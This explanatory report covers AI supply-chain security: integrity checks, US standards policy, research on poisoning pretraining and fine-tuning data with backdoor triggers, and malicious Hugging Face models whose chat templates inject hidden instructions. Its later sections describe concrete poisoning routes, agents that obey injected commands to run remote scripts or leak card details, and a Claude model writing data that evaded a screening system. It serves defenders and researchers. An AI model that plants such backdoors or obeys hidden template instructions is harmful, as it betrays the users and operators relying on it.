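# Security of AI supply chains: model integrity, technical standards and assurance

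## AI supply chains, integrity, standards and assurance

An AI supply chain consists of the data, models, software, infrastructure, hardware and outside services that go into an AI system or that it passes through before reaching its users. Most organizations that run an AI system built little of it themselves. They download a model, install other people's code and rent the machines, and at each of these points a stranger could change what the system does. Supply chain security means preventing, or at least detecting, such changes. One of the US government's tools for this is the technical standard, an agreed document that sets out requirements or methods for a product or process.

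The six-part list comes from *Artificial intelligence and machine learning*, joint guidance by eight national security agencies, as published by New Zealand's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC-NZ). According to the change list in the Australian Cyber Security Centre's version (2026), the Australians revised their own earlier publication in March 2026 with agencies from Canada, Japan, New Zealand, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States (the National Security Agency). The revision added advice on quarantining outside data and testing how models perform. The guidance is for organizations that build or buy AI systems, and buyers can use it to choose questions for vendors.

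### One chatbot and its suppliers

Suppose a benefits agency wants a chatbot to answer questions about housing aid. It cannot afford to train a model, so it downloads an open model (one its developer lets anyone download), connects it to the agency's rulebook and puts the chatbot on its website.

The supply chain starts with web pages, well before the agency is involved. The model's developer used text crawled from the web. Anyone who could edit one of those pages could put words into the training data, as could the firm that ran the crawl, the contractor that cleaned the text and the people who labeled examples. Doing this to make the trained model misbehave is called data poisoning. NCSC-NZ and its partners warn that the size and complexity of datasets make poisoning hard to detect, especially when the data was already bad at its source.

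Changes also enter the supply chain without an attacker. *The Grand Software Supply Chain of AI Systems* (Cesarano and Monperrus, 2026) gives the example of a crawling service that modifies how it removes duplicates, which changes the dataset without a new version number to alert the people who train on it. The paper also cites the Stanford Internet Observatory's discovery of 1,008 instances of child sexual abuse material in LAION-5B, a dataset of five billion samples used to train the image generator Stable Diffusion. Nobody could list all the other generators derived from that dataset.

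Training turns the data into weights, the learned numbers that make up a model. A toy spam filter might have two weights. It adds 3 points for each "free" in a message, subtracts 5 if the recipient knows the sender, and blocks anything that scores above 4. If someone changes the 3 to a 0, the filter lets all spam through, although its program code is unchanged. A chatbot can have billions of weights, and looking at them does not reveal what the chatbot will do.

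The developer, a dishonest employee or an intruder on the training machines can alter the weights, for instance to add a backdoor, a hidden behavior that appears only under a condition its author chose, called the trigger. The housing chatbot might falsely tell applicants that they do not qualify whenever a question contains the words "seven gray herons", but answer every other question correctly. An agency would not find this backdoor by testing ten thousand ordinary questions.

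The developer then uploads the weights to a model hub, a public site for downloading models, such as Hugging Face. More people can now interfere: anyone who steals the developer's login, anyone who uploads a look-alike under a similar name, and the volunteers who repackage popular models. These volunteers often quantize a model, which means storing its weights with fewer bits so that it runs on smaller machines. Cesarano and Monperrus point out that a quantized copy keeps the original's name while its numerical behavior differs. Two agencies that report running the same 70-billion-weight model may therefore be running versions that behave differently. Some model files can also carry program code, which runs when a user loads the file.

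The agency needs software to run the weights, and that software comes from many suppliers. Cesarano and Monperrus assembled a reference stack of 48 open-source projects with documented production use. Those projects declare 4,664 direct dependencies, or other packages they rely on. Including indirect dependencies, the total is 11,508 packages and roughly 392 million lines of code. The stack covers everything from data collection to serving, so one chatbot would not need all of it. But whoever controls a package that the agency does use can publish a new version of it.

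NCSC-NZ and its partners report that in 2024 attackers compromised a published AI library, and people who installed it also got cryptocurrency-mining malware. An agency with an SBOM (software bill of materials, a machine-readable list of the components in a product) can find out in minutes whether it has the compromised package, though an SBOM would not have stopped the attack.

Because the agency rents its computers, its supply chain also includes infrastructure (the cloud platform, its networks and its storage) and hardware (the chips). A cloud administrator could replace the model or redirect users to another one. The makers of drivers and firmware, the low-level programs that operate a chip, could alter what runs on it. The eight agencies consider most of these risks much the same as in conventional computing, so they recommend the familiar precautions of accepting only signed drivers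 and firmware, verifying the software at startup and keeping management networks separate. A complication specific to numerical work is that a driver update can change how a chip does arithmetic, and therefore the model's outputs, without changing any weights.

Outside services are the last of the six parts. The chatbot might send each question to another company's content filter and store its logs with a third company. These companies have their own suppliers, and other customers on the same machines. The agency can rely on little except its contract, so NCSC-NZ and its partners suggest that the contract include audit rights, limits on the use of the agency's data for training, and a clear division of responsibilities.

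The agency's own staff could also alter part of the system, because the rulebook that the chatbot consults is data that an employee can edit at any time without accessing the model.

### Hashes and signatures

A component has integrity if nobody has altered it without authority. The basic way to check this is with a hash, a short fingerprint that a program computes from a file. SHA-256, a widely used method, turns the word "hello" into 64 characters that begin 2cf24dba. For "Hello", with a capital, the result begins 185f8db3. Changing a single byte also changes the hash of a file of many gigabytes. If the developer publishes the hash of the weights, the agency can compute the hash of its download and compare the two.

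The comparison is only as reliable as the source of the published hash. If the hash is on the same hub page as the weights, an intruder who takes over the page can replace both, and the check will still succeed. A digital signature addresses this problem. The developer combines the hash with a private key, a number only the developer holds, and publishes the result. The agency checks that result with the matching public key, which it should have obtained somewhere other than the hub page. An intruder can still replace the file and compute its new hash, but cannot produce a valid signature without the private key.

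Both checks compare a file with what its source released. NCSC-NZ and its partners caution that neither detects changes made before publication. A model that was backdoored before its developer signed it will still have a valid signature.

### Four questions about a component

Discussions of AI security often run together four questions that need different evidence.

| Question | Term | Evidence, for the housing chatbot |
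|---|---|---|
| Is this the component the supplier made? | Integrity | The hash of the download matches the one the developer signed |
| Where did it come from, and how was it made? | Provenance | A record of the training data, the code, the machines and every later change |
| Does it do what it is meant to do? | Assurance | Tests on real housing questions, attempts to break it, monitoring in use |
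| Who checked, and against what? | Conformity assessment | A report by the developer, the agency or an outside laboratory on named requirements |

Integrity is the easiest of these to establish, which is probably why people treat it as a substitute for the rest. But an untampered model can still behave badly. Suppose most of the web pages about housing aid in the chatbot's training data predate the latest change to the income limit, and the agency's rulebook does not cover the point. The chatbot could wrongly tell a family that its income is too high for aid, even though the hash matches, the signature verifies and everyone in the chain was honest. The eight agencies do count low-quality data as a supply chain risk. For most risks, their guidance gives a code from the catalog of attacks on machine learning published by the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the federal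 standards agency. The entry for low-quality data is "None" because the risk does not involve an attack.

A supplier's own changes can have a similar effect. Cesarano and Monperrus cite a benchmark on which the accuracy of OpenAI's GPT-4 at identifying prime numbers fell from 84% to 51% over three months. Such a drop is bad for a customer who had built a product around the earlier behavior, but it was not a breach of integrity, because OpenAI was entitled to update its model.

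Provenance is harder to establish for a model than for ordinary software. A skeptic can often rebuild ordinary software from its source code and compare hashes, and a mismatch is a sign of tampering. Training, however, does not repeat exactly, because computers round numbers and the order in which they add them can change the result. For example, in arithmetic that keeps three digits, 100 + 0.4 rounds to 100, and adding another 0.4 still gives 100. Adding the two small numbers first gives a total of 100.8, which rounds to 101. A cluster of chips does not always add in the same order, and the tiny differences compound over millions of training steps. Two runs of the same procedure therefore produce different weights even without tampering, so a mismatch is not evidence of it.

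That leaves the training system's record of its own work, but an attacker who controls the training cluster can produce a backdoored model together with a valid record of how it was made. Cesarano and Monperrus propose splitting up the process to reduce this risk. Steps that repeat exactly, such as preparing the data or quantizing the finished weights, can be verified with ordinary hash checks, so that only the training itself depends on trusting the record. That seems sensible, though training is also the step in which an attacker would insert a backdoor.

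Assurance is justified confidence, based on evidence, that a system does what it is meant to do. Integrity and provenance contribute to it. A matching hash lets the agency apply test results from one copy of the model to another, but only if it has tested the first copy at length. Provenance matters because a model of unknown origin might do well on every test the agency thinks of, and those results would be real evidence about how it answers housing questions but almost none about what it does when herons are mentioned.

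Conformity assessment determines whether a standard's requirements are met. The supplier can assess itself and sign a statement that it follows the required practices, which is called self-attestation. The buyer or an independent laboratory can also do the assessment. An outside assessor has less reason to be lenient, but even a flawless assessment covers only what the standard requires. If the standard requires a developer to sign its releases, for example, the assessment shows only whether the developer signs them.

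### Kinds of federal technical standard

NIST's *U.S. Leadership in AI* (2019), a plan for federal work on AI standards, uses the international definition of a standard. It is a document of rules or guidelines, meant for repeated use, that its writers agreed on by consensus and a recognized organization approved. In the United States, private organizations produce most of these documents as voluntary consensus standards, meaning that companies, academics and government experts negotiate the text and companies are free to ignore the result. For AI, the main venues include the engineers' association IEEE and a joint committee of two international standards bodies, ISO and IEC, formed in October 2017. Circular A-119, issued by the White House budget office, directs federal agencies to use voluntary standards where practicable, partly to save the cost of writing their own and partly to draw on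 private expertise.

NIST also writes its own guidelines, including a catalog of attacks on machine learning and SP 800-53, a large catalog of security controls. NIST is not a regulator, so its guidelines bind a private company only if something else makes them binding.

When a voluntary standard becomes binding, it is often through a contract. The government can cite the standard or a NIST guideline in a purchase, or write its own requirement, and a supplier that wants the sale has to comply. In January 2025, an executive order published on govinfo told officials to propose contract language for software suppliers. Suppliers would have had to give the federal cybersecurity agency CISA machine-readable attestations of secure development, supporting material and a list of their civilian agency customers. A new president struck those provisions in June 2025 (Federal Register, 2025). Requirements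 that depend on contract language can be strong, but they may not last long. Section 1513 of the defense authorization act for fiscal year 2026 also uses contracts, in this case for AI, and has the backing of Congress.

In its 2019 plan, NIST prefers performance requirements to method requirements because they leave suppliers free to find their own solutions. This is good advice where performance can be measured. For the agency's housing chatbot, a performance requirement would be that the model contains no backdoor, and a method requirement would be that the developer signs every file of weights. The agency wants a model without a backdoor, but it can readily check only the signatures. NIST acknowledged in 2019 that the ability to measure the trustworthiness of AI systems was limited.

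NIST warns that a standard written too early may not fit the technology once it matures, and that one written too late may come after the market has settled on something else.

### Executive Order 13859 and the 2019 plan

On February 11, 2019, President Trump signed Executive Order 13859, published in the Federal Register as *Maintaining American Leadership in Artificial Intelligence* (2019). Most of the order concerns research money, access to federal data and training for workers. But section 2(d), one of its six objectives for the agencies that carry it out, calls for technical standards that "minimize vulnerability to attacks from malicious actors". The standards should also serve the government's aims of encouraging innovation and earning the public's trust in AI.

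This instruction is ambitious because it concerns what standards achieve as well as whether they exist. The order provides few means of carrying it out. Section 6(d) gives NIST 180 days to produce a plan for federal engagement in AI standards. The plan must cover the government's priority needs, the standards bodies that agencies should join, and the opportunities and challenges for American leadership, but it is not required to cover attacks.

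NIST delivered the plan on August 9, 2019, after a public request that drew 97 comments and a workshop with more than 400 participants. In both the summary and the first chapter, NIST quotes the objective from section 2(d) but replaces the words about attacks, which follow "technical standards", with an ellipsis. This does not look like deliberate concealment, because the full sentence appears in an appendix and NIST's request for comments had paraphrased it with the attacks included. Still, someone who read only the main chapters would not learn that the president had asked for standards that resist attack.

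Security has a small place in the body of the plan. NIST names nine areas of focus for AI standards, among them terminology, data, metrics, safety, risk management and trustworthiness. It lists security as one of seven qualities under trustworthiness, alongside accuracy, explainability, resiliency, safety, reliability and objectivity. Trustworthiness is the only one of the nine areas for which NIST's survey found no finished standards. NIST describes work on security as in its "formative stages" and in need of research before anyone can write good requirements.

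That was a fair judgment of AI in 2019, but less fair of the supply chain as a whole, much of which is ordinary software and hardware. NIST recognized that cybersecurity standards from other fields could apply to AI, and advised agencies to look at those before starting new ones. The plan has no comparable advice on how to tell whether someone has altered a model's weights or poisoned its data. Its four recommendations are better coordination among agencies, research on trustworthiness, partnerships with industry and engagement abroad, and none of them mentions attackers. A congressional committee later asked about progress on those recommendations and about careers for standards experts, according to NIST's report to Congress.

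Executive Order 13859 appears to be still in force. GAO's *Artificial Intelligence* (2025), a review by the congressional watchdog, includes it among the six executive orders from which GAO drew agencies' AI requirements as of July 2025. The review notes that President Trump had rescinded President Biden's 2023 order on AI, but does not report that he rescinded this one. AGORA's *Maintaining American Leadership in Artificial Intelligence (EO 13859)* (2019), a policy database entry, also lists the order as enacted and shows no revocation.

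On September 29, 2026, President Trump ordered the executive branch to replace the term "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence" (SI), according to the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026). Greenberg Traurig's law firm summary, *Trump Administration*, indicates that historical documents and the definition of AI in federal law keep their wording. The 2019 order therefore keeps its original wording, while newer federal documents on the same subject may use "SI".

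The order still stands, but it has little force against a supplier. Its objectives are addressed to federal agencies, and under section 10 it creates no right that anyone can enforce in court against the government. Section 2(d) would affect the maker of the housing chatbot's model only if an agency had written it into a contract as a specific requirement.

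## Poisoned training data and the 250-document experiment

*Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025) reports that, for the models trained in the study, an attack's success depended on the number of poisoned documents rather than their share of the training data. 250 documents were enough for the smallest model and for one more than 20 times its size. Earlier researchers had assumed that an attacker controlled a fixed share of the data, such as 0.1%. This made large models look fairly safe, because 0.1% of a large model's training data is more text than most attackers could plant. If an agency turned section 2(d) into a contract requirement on training data, the easiest rule to write would also be based on a percentage, such as allowing no more than 0.001% of the text to come from an attacker.

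### Seventy-two models and a nonsense trigger

The researchers, most of them at the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute, pretrained models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion weights. Pretraining is the first and longest stage of training, on a huge body of general text. Each model got about 20 tokens per weight (a token is a word or a piece of one), a common rule for making good use of a fixed amount of computing. They also trained the two smaller sizes on half and on double that number of tokens. They scattered 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents at random through the data and trained three models for each combination, 72 in total.

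Each poisoned document began with up to 1,000 characters of ordinary text, followed by the trigger, the word SUDO in angle brackets, and then several hundred randomly chosen tokens. The aim was to teach the model to produce gibberish after the trigger. This sabotage is crude, but researchers can measure it during pretraining. A backdoor that makes a model obey harmful requests is detectable only after the model has been trained to refuse them.

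Souly and colleagues measured the gibberish by its perplexity, which is how hard a text is to predict. A series of coin tosses has a perplexity of 2, and a series of die rolls 6. Sensible prose has a low perplexity and random tokens a very high one. Each model continued 300 test passages with and without the trigger, and the attack counted as a success if the trigger raised perplexity by more than 50, the point at which the text was noticeably worse. The attack failed with 100 poisoned documents but worked with 250 at every model size, where the increase was above 200 by the end of training.

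### Why a percentage limit does not protect

The poisoned documents averaged 1,680 tokens, so 250 of them come to 420,000 tokens. That is 0.0035% of the 12 billion tokens used to train the smallest model (20 for each of its 600 million parameters) and 0.00016% of the 260 billion used to train the largest. The table applies the imaginary contract's cap of 0.001% to each model size.

| Weights | Training tokens | Share taken by 250 documents | Poisoned documents a 0.001% cap would allow |
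|---|---|---|---|
| 600 million | 12 billion | 0.0035% | 71 |
| 2 billion | 40 billion | 0.0011% | 238 |
| 7 billion | 140 billion | 0.0003% | 833 |
| 13 billion | 260 billion | 0.00016% | 1,548 |

The cap would stop the attack on the smallest model but allow six times as many poisoned documents as necessary into the largest model's training data. For a model trained on 10 trillion tokens, it would allow nearly 60,000. Lowering the percentage would only somewhat raise the model size at which the cap fails to stop the attack.

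A limit on the number of poisoned documents, such as "fewer than 100", would track the danger better, but nobody could check it without first finding the documents. Rules about how data enters the training set are therefore more useful in a standard than rules about how much of it may be poisoned.

It is not settled why the number of poisoned documents matters more than their share of the training data. Souly and colleagues point out that larger models are trained on more clean text, which might dilute the poison, but also learn more from each example. The trigger's rarity probably helps the attacker, since training on clean text that never contains the trigger doesn't teach the model to stop responding to it.

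The finding also held for a different backdoor. The team resumed training Pythia, an open model with 6.9 billion weights, and taught it to switch from English to German in response to a trigger. They varied the poisoned share from 0.1% to 5%, and success again depended on the number of poisoned examples rather than the share. The backdoored Pythia did about as well as the original on standard benchmarks.

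### Fine-tuning needs even fewer

Fine-tuning is further training on a much smaller dataset, for instance to turn a raw model into an assistant or adapt it to housing questions. An agency might do this itself or hire a contractor. Souly and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an open model from Meta, to refuse harmful requests unless a trigger followed them. Increasing the clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples barely changed the number of poisoned examples they needed.

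The team also used OpenAI's public fine-tuning service to teach GPT-3.5 Turbo the switch to German. Between 50 and 90 poisoned examples gave a success rate above 80%, whether the dataset had 1,000, 10,000 or 100,000 examples in total. But the requirement ranged from 20 to 90 examples when the team varied the learning rate, a setting for how far each example moves the weights.

In *The 'Sure' Trap*, Tan, Huang and Li (2025) found a similar threshold of about 50 examples with data that looks more innocent. They attached a one-word trigger to harmful questions and paired each question with only the answer "Sure". The data contained no harmful answers, so a filter that looks for them would find nothing to remove. The Llama models they fine-tuned still answered new harmful questions when the trigger was present, while GPT-3.5 mostly replied "Sure" and stopped.

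### How strangers get text into training data

An attacker who works for a data contractor can write poisoned examples directly, but an outsider has to put them on the web and get them into a dataset. *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical* (Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues, 2023) described two ways to do this with certainty.

One attack works because many image datasets are only lists of web addresses and captions. Users have to download the images from those addresses, perhaps years after the list came out. By then some of the domain names have expired, and anyone who buys one can put a different picture at the old address. The researchers calculated that an attacker could have controlled 0.01% of LAION-400M, or about 40,000 images, for $60 a year. They replaced only 1,000 images in a private copy of the dataset, and the model they trained on it misclassified a chosen picture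 as they intended 60% of the time.

The other way is to edit Wikipedia. Volunteers usually undo vandalism within minutes, but developers train on periodic snapshots of the encyclopedia, and the program that makes the snapshots goes through the articles in a predictable order. A malicious edit made just before the program reaches an article stays in the snapshot permanently, even if a volunteer removes it from the live page five minutes later.

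Carlini and colleagues looked for signs that anyone had used expired domains in this way and found none. They warned the maintainers of the ten datasets they had studied, and the maintainers of six adopted a form of hash checking.

An attacker needs neither route if strangers can write on ordinary web pages. Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026), in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, estimated how often a planted comment would end up in a training set. They sampled 181,857 pages from Common Crawl, a public archive of the web that supplies most pretraining text, and found comment sections on 3.4% of them. In a simulation, 71.9% of planted comments survived the page's conversion to plain text, and 5.5% of those pages then passed one open dataset's language and quality filters. Multiplying the three rates gives an estimate that 0.13% of pages would carry a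 planted comment into the training set.

At that rate, an attacker would have to try about 190,000 pages to get 250 documents into the data. Only about 6,500 of those pages would have a comment section, a number that automated posting could easily handle. The estimate is uncertain because the team posted nothing on real sites, some sites have defenses against bots that a saved page does not show, and the big AI companies may crawl and filter differently. The same method also ruled out automated advertisements, a route that looks just as promising. Text in these ads almost never reaches the dataset because the crawler saves the page before they load.

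### Whether the poison survives later training

Poisoned pretraining data may not affect the finished product, because developers train a model much further before they release it. Souly and colleagues acknowledge that they did not demonstrate a complete attack. When they continued Pythia's training on clean text, the backdoor slowly weakened. They also imitated safety training by teaching the poisoned models to answer German questions in English. A hundred such examples cut the backdoor's success rate on GPT-3.5 Turbo to below 30%, and 2,000 brought it close to zero on Pythia. However, these examples directly targeted the behavior that the backdoor produced, and a developer who does not know what a backdoor does may not have examples that target it so directly.

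Graf and colleagues also found that later training removed most of the effect. They planted comments in the training data that favored one company over a competitor, such as Citroën over Renault. When these comments made up 0.1% of tokens, their largest model (1.3 billion weights) favored the promoted company in 71.5% of tests, compared with 52.5% for a clean model. After ordinary instruction training, the figures fell to 54.0% and 51.3%. Small models kept more of the bias than large ones.

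The most worrying contrary result comes from *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (Hu, Hu and colleagues, 2026), a study of agents, which are models that carry out tasks by running commands on a computer. The researchers pretrained models of 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion weights on 100 billion tokens of web text, 0.1% of it poisoned. They then used only clean data to turn each model into an agent in three stages: imitation of good examples, training on preferences between answers, and practice on tasks that a program can grade. The backdoor made the agent download and run a program from the attacker's server, so the attacker could decide long afterward what the program should do.

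In the best-performing version, the trigger was a file path containing the target company's name. Such a path appears on the company's own machines without the attacker's help. After all the clean training, the 4-billion-weight agent ran the command at least once in 32 tries on 92.7% of the test requests. The figure was 51.9% for the middle-sized model and 13.1% for the smallest. On a separate set of ordinary requests without the trigger, the agents never ran the command, and their skills matched those of unpoisoned agents.

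Counting an attack as successful if it works once in 32 tries is a generous measure. If the tries were independent, an agent that ran the command only 8% of the time would score about 93%. Hu and colleagues defend the measure by arguing that a deployed agent meets the trigger repeatedly and the attacker needs only one success. That is reasonable for a command that can take over a machine, but less so for a backdoor that only produces a bad answer.

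The form of the poison made the difference. Sample conversations in which an agent obeyed the trigger barely survived (3.2% for the same trigger and model size), while ordinary prose that stated the rule as a fact, in the style of a changelog or a forum answer, survived very well. This may explain part of the disagreement with Graf and colleagues, whose poison consisted of questions and answers, but it does not explain why larger models kept more of the poison in one experiment and less in the other.

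The result also required far more poisoned data. A share of 0.1% was about 500,000 short documents, 2,000 times as many as in the experiment by Souly and colleagues. With 2,500 documents and a weaker trigger (a rare string of characters), the largest agent ran the command on 1.4% of requests, a figure that comes from a single training run. There is good evidence that 250 documents can make a model produce gibberish and that a much larger attack can make an agent dangerous, but nobody has shown that 250 documents can make an agent dangerous.

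All these models are small by 2026 standards. Frontier developers also tend to train on specially selected text between pretraining and fine-tuning, and Hu and colleagues note that it is unknown how this stage changes the effect of poisoned data.

### When clean data makes poison stronger

A developer worried that a dataset is poisoned might mix it with plenty of good data. This made little difference in the experiments by Souly and colleagues. In *Homeopathic Learning*, Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) found cases in which the mixing itself creates the backdoor.

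Researchers told Qwen3-8B, a small open model, to answer only in German, and had it continue lists of numbers for a user named Michael. They kept only replies that were pure lists of numbers, so the data contained no German. A model's output can still carry faint statistical traces of its habits, which a copy of the same model can pick up in training. Fine-tuning a fresh copy on 5,000 of these lists had no visible effect. Then they added 100,000 lists that Qwen had written for other users without the German instruction. The copy now answered in German to 72% of prompts that mentioned Michael, and still answered everyone else in English.

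They attribute this to an ambiguity in the 5,000 lists. The number task and the name Michael always occur together, so either could be the trigger for the German. Training tends to link the German to the task, because that takes a smaller change to the weights. Ordinary conversation contains no number task, so no German appears. The clean lists contain the task without German, which rules out the task and leaves the name as the trigger.

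Clarke and colleagues put this into a simple statistical model:

L = 1 / (1 + c/p + c/(a + qn))

L is the fraction of the hidden trait that appears in conversation when the trigger is present. There are p poisoned examples and n clean ones, and q measures how closely the clean examples resemble the poisoned ones, from 0 to 1. The constants a and c represent how strongly training resists tying the trait to the task and to the trigger, respectively, and c is much larger than a. With illustrative values of a = 50 and c = 1,500, L is 0.03 for 5,000 poisoned examples alone. Adding 100,000 closely matched clean examples raises it to 0.76. If the clean data is unrelated (q = 0), L stays at 0.03. Similarly, replacing the clean lists with general instructions in the experiment produced no German. The formula does not account for every result, since enough poisoned data sometimes worked without clean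 data.

German answers are harmless, but the team saw the same pattern with worse behavior. They fine-tuned Qwen on examples of an assistant cheating to satisfy a grader, with an instruction that asked it to cheat. When tested with the same instruction on unrelated questions, the model gave misaligned answers, such as hostile or harmful ones, 6.7% of the time, not far above the original model's 4.3%. The rate was 15.7% when only 20% of the training examples showed cheating and the rest were normal.

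This matters for any standard that would certify datasets one at a time. An inspector could train a test model on the 5,000 lists, find nothing, and approve them. The 100,000 clean lists would rightly pass too. The backdoor appears only when the two sets are combined, which a developer might do unknowingly. Tests therefore need to cover the final mixture and be repeated whenever its composition changes. The evidence so far comes from fine-tuning two small language models and a tiny image classifier, so it justifies caution about approving datasets separately but doesn't yet show how common the problem is.

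### Requirements for training data

**Recorded sources.** A standard could require developers to record where each document came from, when they collected it and who supplied it. The record is most useful after an attack. A developer who learns that a contractor was dishonest can find that contractor's examples and the models trained on them. It is much less useful for noticing the attack, because the recorded source of a poisoned comment is a legitimate website. Graf and colleagues suggest separating comments from the rest of a page, giving less weight to pages where anyone can post without logging in, and comparing snapshots of a page to see what visitors have added. All of this requires records that distinguish the site owner's text from the visitors', and current filters mostly judge whole documents. (Whether anyone can trust a developer's records is a separate problem, which signatures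 only partly solve.)

Publishing a hash for each image alongside its web address stops attackers from poisoning a dataset by buying expired domains, but only if someone checks the hashes. Carlini and colleagues found two older face datasets that came with hashes, which nearly all the download tools ignored. Any requirement to publish hashes should therefore also require that they be verified. Strict checks would also discard harmless images, because websites resize and replace images for innocent reasons. Nine months after the release of LAION-400M, some 183 million of its 408 million images had changed and would have failed a strict check, though the researchers found nothing malicious among those they sampled. Storing the images themselves avoids this problem but raises problems of copyright, privacy and disk space.

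A snapshot also preserves any poison present when it was taken. For Wikipedia, Carlini and colleagues recommend visiting articles in random order, or holding edits back until moderators have had time to reverse the bad ones. These measures take little effort, and a standard could easily require them. Voluntary adoption has been patchy. Three large datasets released after the researchers' warning still had no hashes.

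**Filtering.** The filters in the study by Graf and colleagues rejected about 94% of the pages with planted comments, although nobody had designed them to catch attackers. An attacker would therefore have to plant roughly 18 times as many pages to get the same number through. That is useful protection, but an attacker who expects losses can plant more. If an attacker plants 10,000 documents, a filter has to catch more than 99% of them to let fewer than 100 through, even when the poison is a list of numbers, the word "Sure" or a changelog. In a stress test reported in *Automated Subtle Emergent Misalignment Research* (Balcells Obeso, Qi and colleagues, 2026), a Claude model that could practice against the screening system eventually wrote data that passed it and still made a small model misaligned. A standard can reasonably require filtering, but a supplier's statement that it filtered the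 data is weak evidence that the data is clean.

**Limits on who can add data** are most practical for fine-tuning, where the datasets are small and the contributors are usually known. A few dozen examples can be enough to create a backdoor, so a contractor who supplies 500 of 100,000 examples (0.5%) has ample room to plant one. A standard could require verified identities, review by a second person, and a cap on how many unreviewed examples any one contributor can add. For pretraining, the equivalent would be to use only licensed or otherwise trusted sources, which would mean giving up much of the web.

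Because none of these measures guarantees clean data, Hu and colleagues think it is more practical to control what a deployed agent can do, for example by running it in a restricted environment and asking a person to approve risky commands. Unlike searching the finished model for backdoors, these controls do not require knowing what is in the weights. They also suit the kind of performance requirement NIST prefers. A buyer can test in an afternoon whether the agent's environment blocks a program downloaded from an unknown server. Such controls would do little for the housing chatbot, because its backdoor gives an applicant a wrong answer without running any command that could be blocked.

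## Malicious model files on Hugging Face

An attacker can tamper with a finished model without access to its training data. Hugging Face, the largest model hub, lets anyone open an account and upload a modified copy of a popular model, which other people may be running the same day. Depending on its format, a model file can start a program on the user's computer or add instructions to the user's conversation with the model.

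### Pickle, safetensors and GGUF

Pickle is Python's general-purpose format for saving data, and many models still use it. A pickle file is a list of steps for rebuilding something in memory, and a step can call almost any function available to Python. In a normal model file, the steps create grids of numbers and fill them with the model's weights. A malicious file has an extra step that, for instance, sends the user's passwords to a server, and the computer runs that step while loading the model. Some other formats have the same weakness. Hugging Face's documentation page *Third-party scanner* also warns about Keras models, which can include layers made of arbitrary code.

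Safetensors files hold only tensors, the grids of numbers that make up the weights, and a list of each tensor's name, shape and position, so they contain no instructions to run. Düzgün (2026) explains in *GGUF LLM Models with Hidden Malware on Hugging Face Reached 2400+ Victims* that the loader also rejects a file if the listed tensors do not fill it exactly. For example, a file with room for 1,200 bytes of tensors will not open if its list accounts for only 1,000.

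GGUF is a single-file format for quantized models, popular with people who run chatbots on their own machines. Fogel, Cohen and colleagues (2026), in *Inference-Time Backdoors via Chat Templates*, counted more than 1.8 million GGUF files on Hugging Face in April 2026. Each file contains, in order, a header, a table of metadata that usually includes a chat template, a table of tensors, and the weights. The programs that run these models, such as llama.cpp and LM Studio, read only the parts that the header points to and ignore anything after the last tensor. An attacker can put an entire program there, and the model will still load and answer as usual.

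| Format | Contents | Can loading it run an attacker's program? | Where the chat template is |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pickle | Steps for rebuilding Python objects, including the weights | Yes, unless the loader restricts the steps | A separate file |
| Safetensors | Tensors and a list describing them | No | A separate file |
| GGUF | Header, metadata, chat template and weights | Not by design | Inside the model file |

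A rule banning pickle files would remove the most direct attack, and a buyer can check compliance in seconds. The rule would not cover chat templates, which accompany models in all three formats.

### What a chat template does

A language model receives a conversation as one long text, with markers that show who wrote each part. The chat template is the small program that assembles this text before every reply. For the housing chatbot, it would combine the agency's instruction ("Answer from the rulebook"), the applicant's question and a marker for the start of the answer.

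Since the template is a program, it can also contain conditions. Fogel and colleagues write the attack as a formula, in which m is the conversation, T(m) is the text that the original template produces, τ is the trigger and π is the attacker's instruction. The poisoned template T′ produces:

T′(m) = π + T(m), if the user's latest message contains τ

T′(m) = T(m), otherwise

The attacker's instruction goes above the agency's own, at the top, where models tend to give instructions the most weight. An applicant who mentioned seven gray herons would see the question and a false answer, but not the instruction that caused it. Without the trigger, the two templates produce identical text, so ordinary test questions would not reveal the difference. The attack leaves the developer's weights unchanged. Unlike a backdoor in the weights, though, the instruction is readable by anyone who opens the template.

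Pillar Security, an AI security company where two of the researchers work, first described poisoned GGUF templates in July 2025, and *BadTemplate* (2026) presents a similar attack. Fogel and colleagues tested 18 open models from seven families. Each model answered 500 factual questions with the original template and with the poisoned one, both with and without the trigger "please answer precisely". The hidden instruction was to give plausible wrong answers. Average accuracy was about 90% with the original template, and neither the trigger nor the poisoned template changed it much alone, but together they reduced it to 15%. For example, when asked what Nikola Tesla's father had planned for his son, a model with the poisoned template and the trigger confidently answered that he was to be a doctor, when the correct answer is a priest.

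The same method worked on agents. In simulated office, banking and travel tasks, the poisoned template got two of three models to carry out the attacker's goal in 61% and 69% of triggered runs. The third, Qwen3-8B, did so in 19%, mostly because it focused on the user's task or ran out of space for its reasoning. Its lower rate therefore doesn't indicate better judgment. A separate web-browsing agent sent the user's card details to the attacker in all four triggered trials, then completed the purchase normally.

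Defenses against malicious text in emails or web pages made little difference, because the template adds its instruction somewhere else. One defense cut the attack's success rate against one model from 83% to 36%, but the agent using that model could then no longer complete any ordinary task.

### The November 2026 scan

Malicious models have also been found outside the laboratory. On November 26, 2026, Düzgün, a security researcher who runs the Malspark project, scanned all 3,273,389 public model repositories on Hugging Face (a repository holds the files for one model's page). Five contained malicious GGUF models. They came from two accounts and had 2,428 downloads by the next day. All five were advertised as "uncensored", meaning they no longer refuse harmful requests.

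An account called timdedid had published three of them. When a user's message contained "What is", the template inserted a fake system instruction for an AI agent to download a script and run it secretly. Düzgün could not retrieve the script, so its purpose is unknown. If the housing chatbot used this template, applicants would often trigger it with questions like "What is the income limit?", but the chatbot could not carry out the instruction unless it had permission to run commands.

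The other account, Mir2k, hid a Windows program after the last tensor of each of its two files. Its template added an instruction for the model to begin every answer with a command. If the user copied and ran that command, it extracted the program from the model file and started it. According to ThreatRoundup's *Poisoned AI Models on Hugging Face Hid a RAT* (2026), the program could steal browser passwords, record keystrokes and webcam images, and mine cryptocurrency. Loading the model did not start the program, and antivirus software raised no alert on the files.

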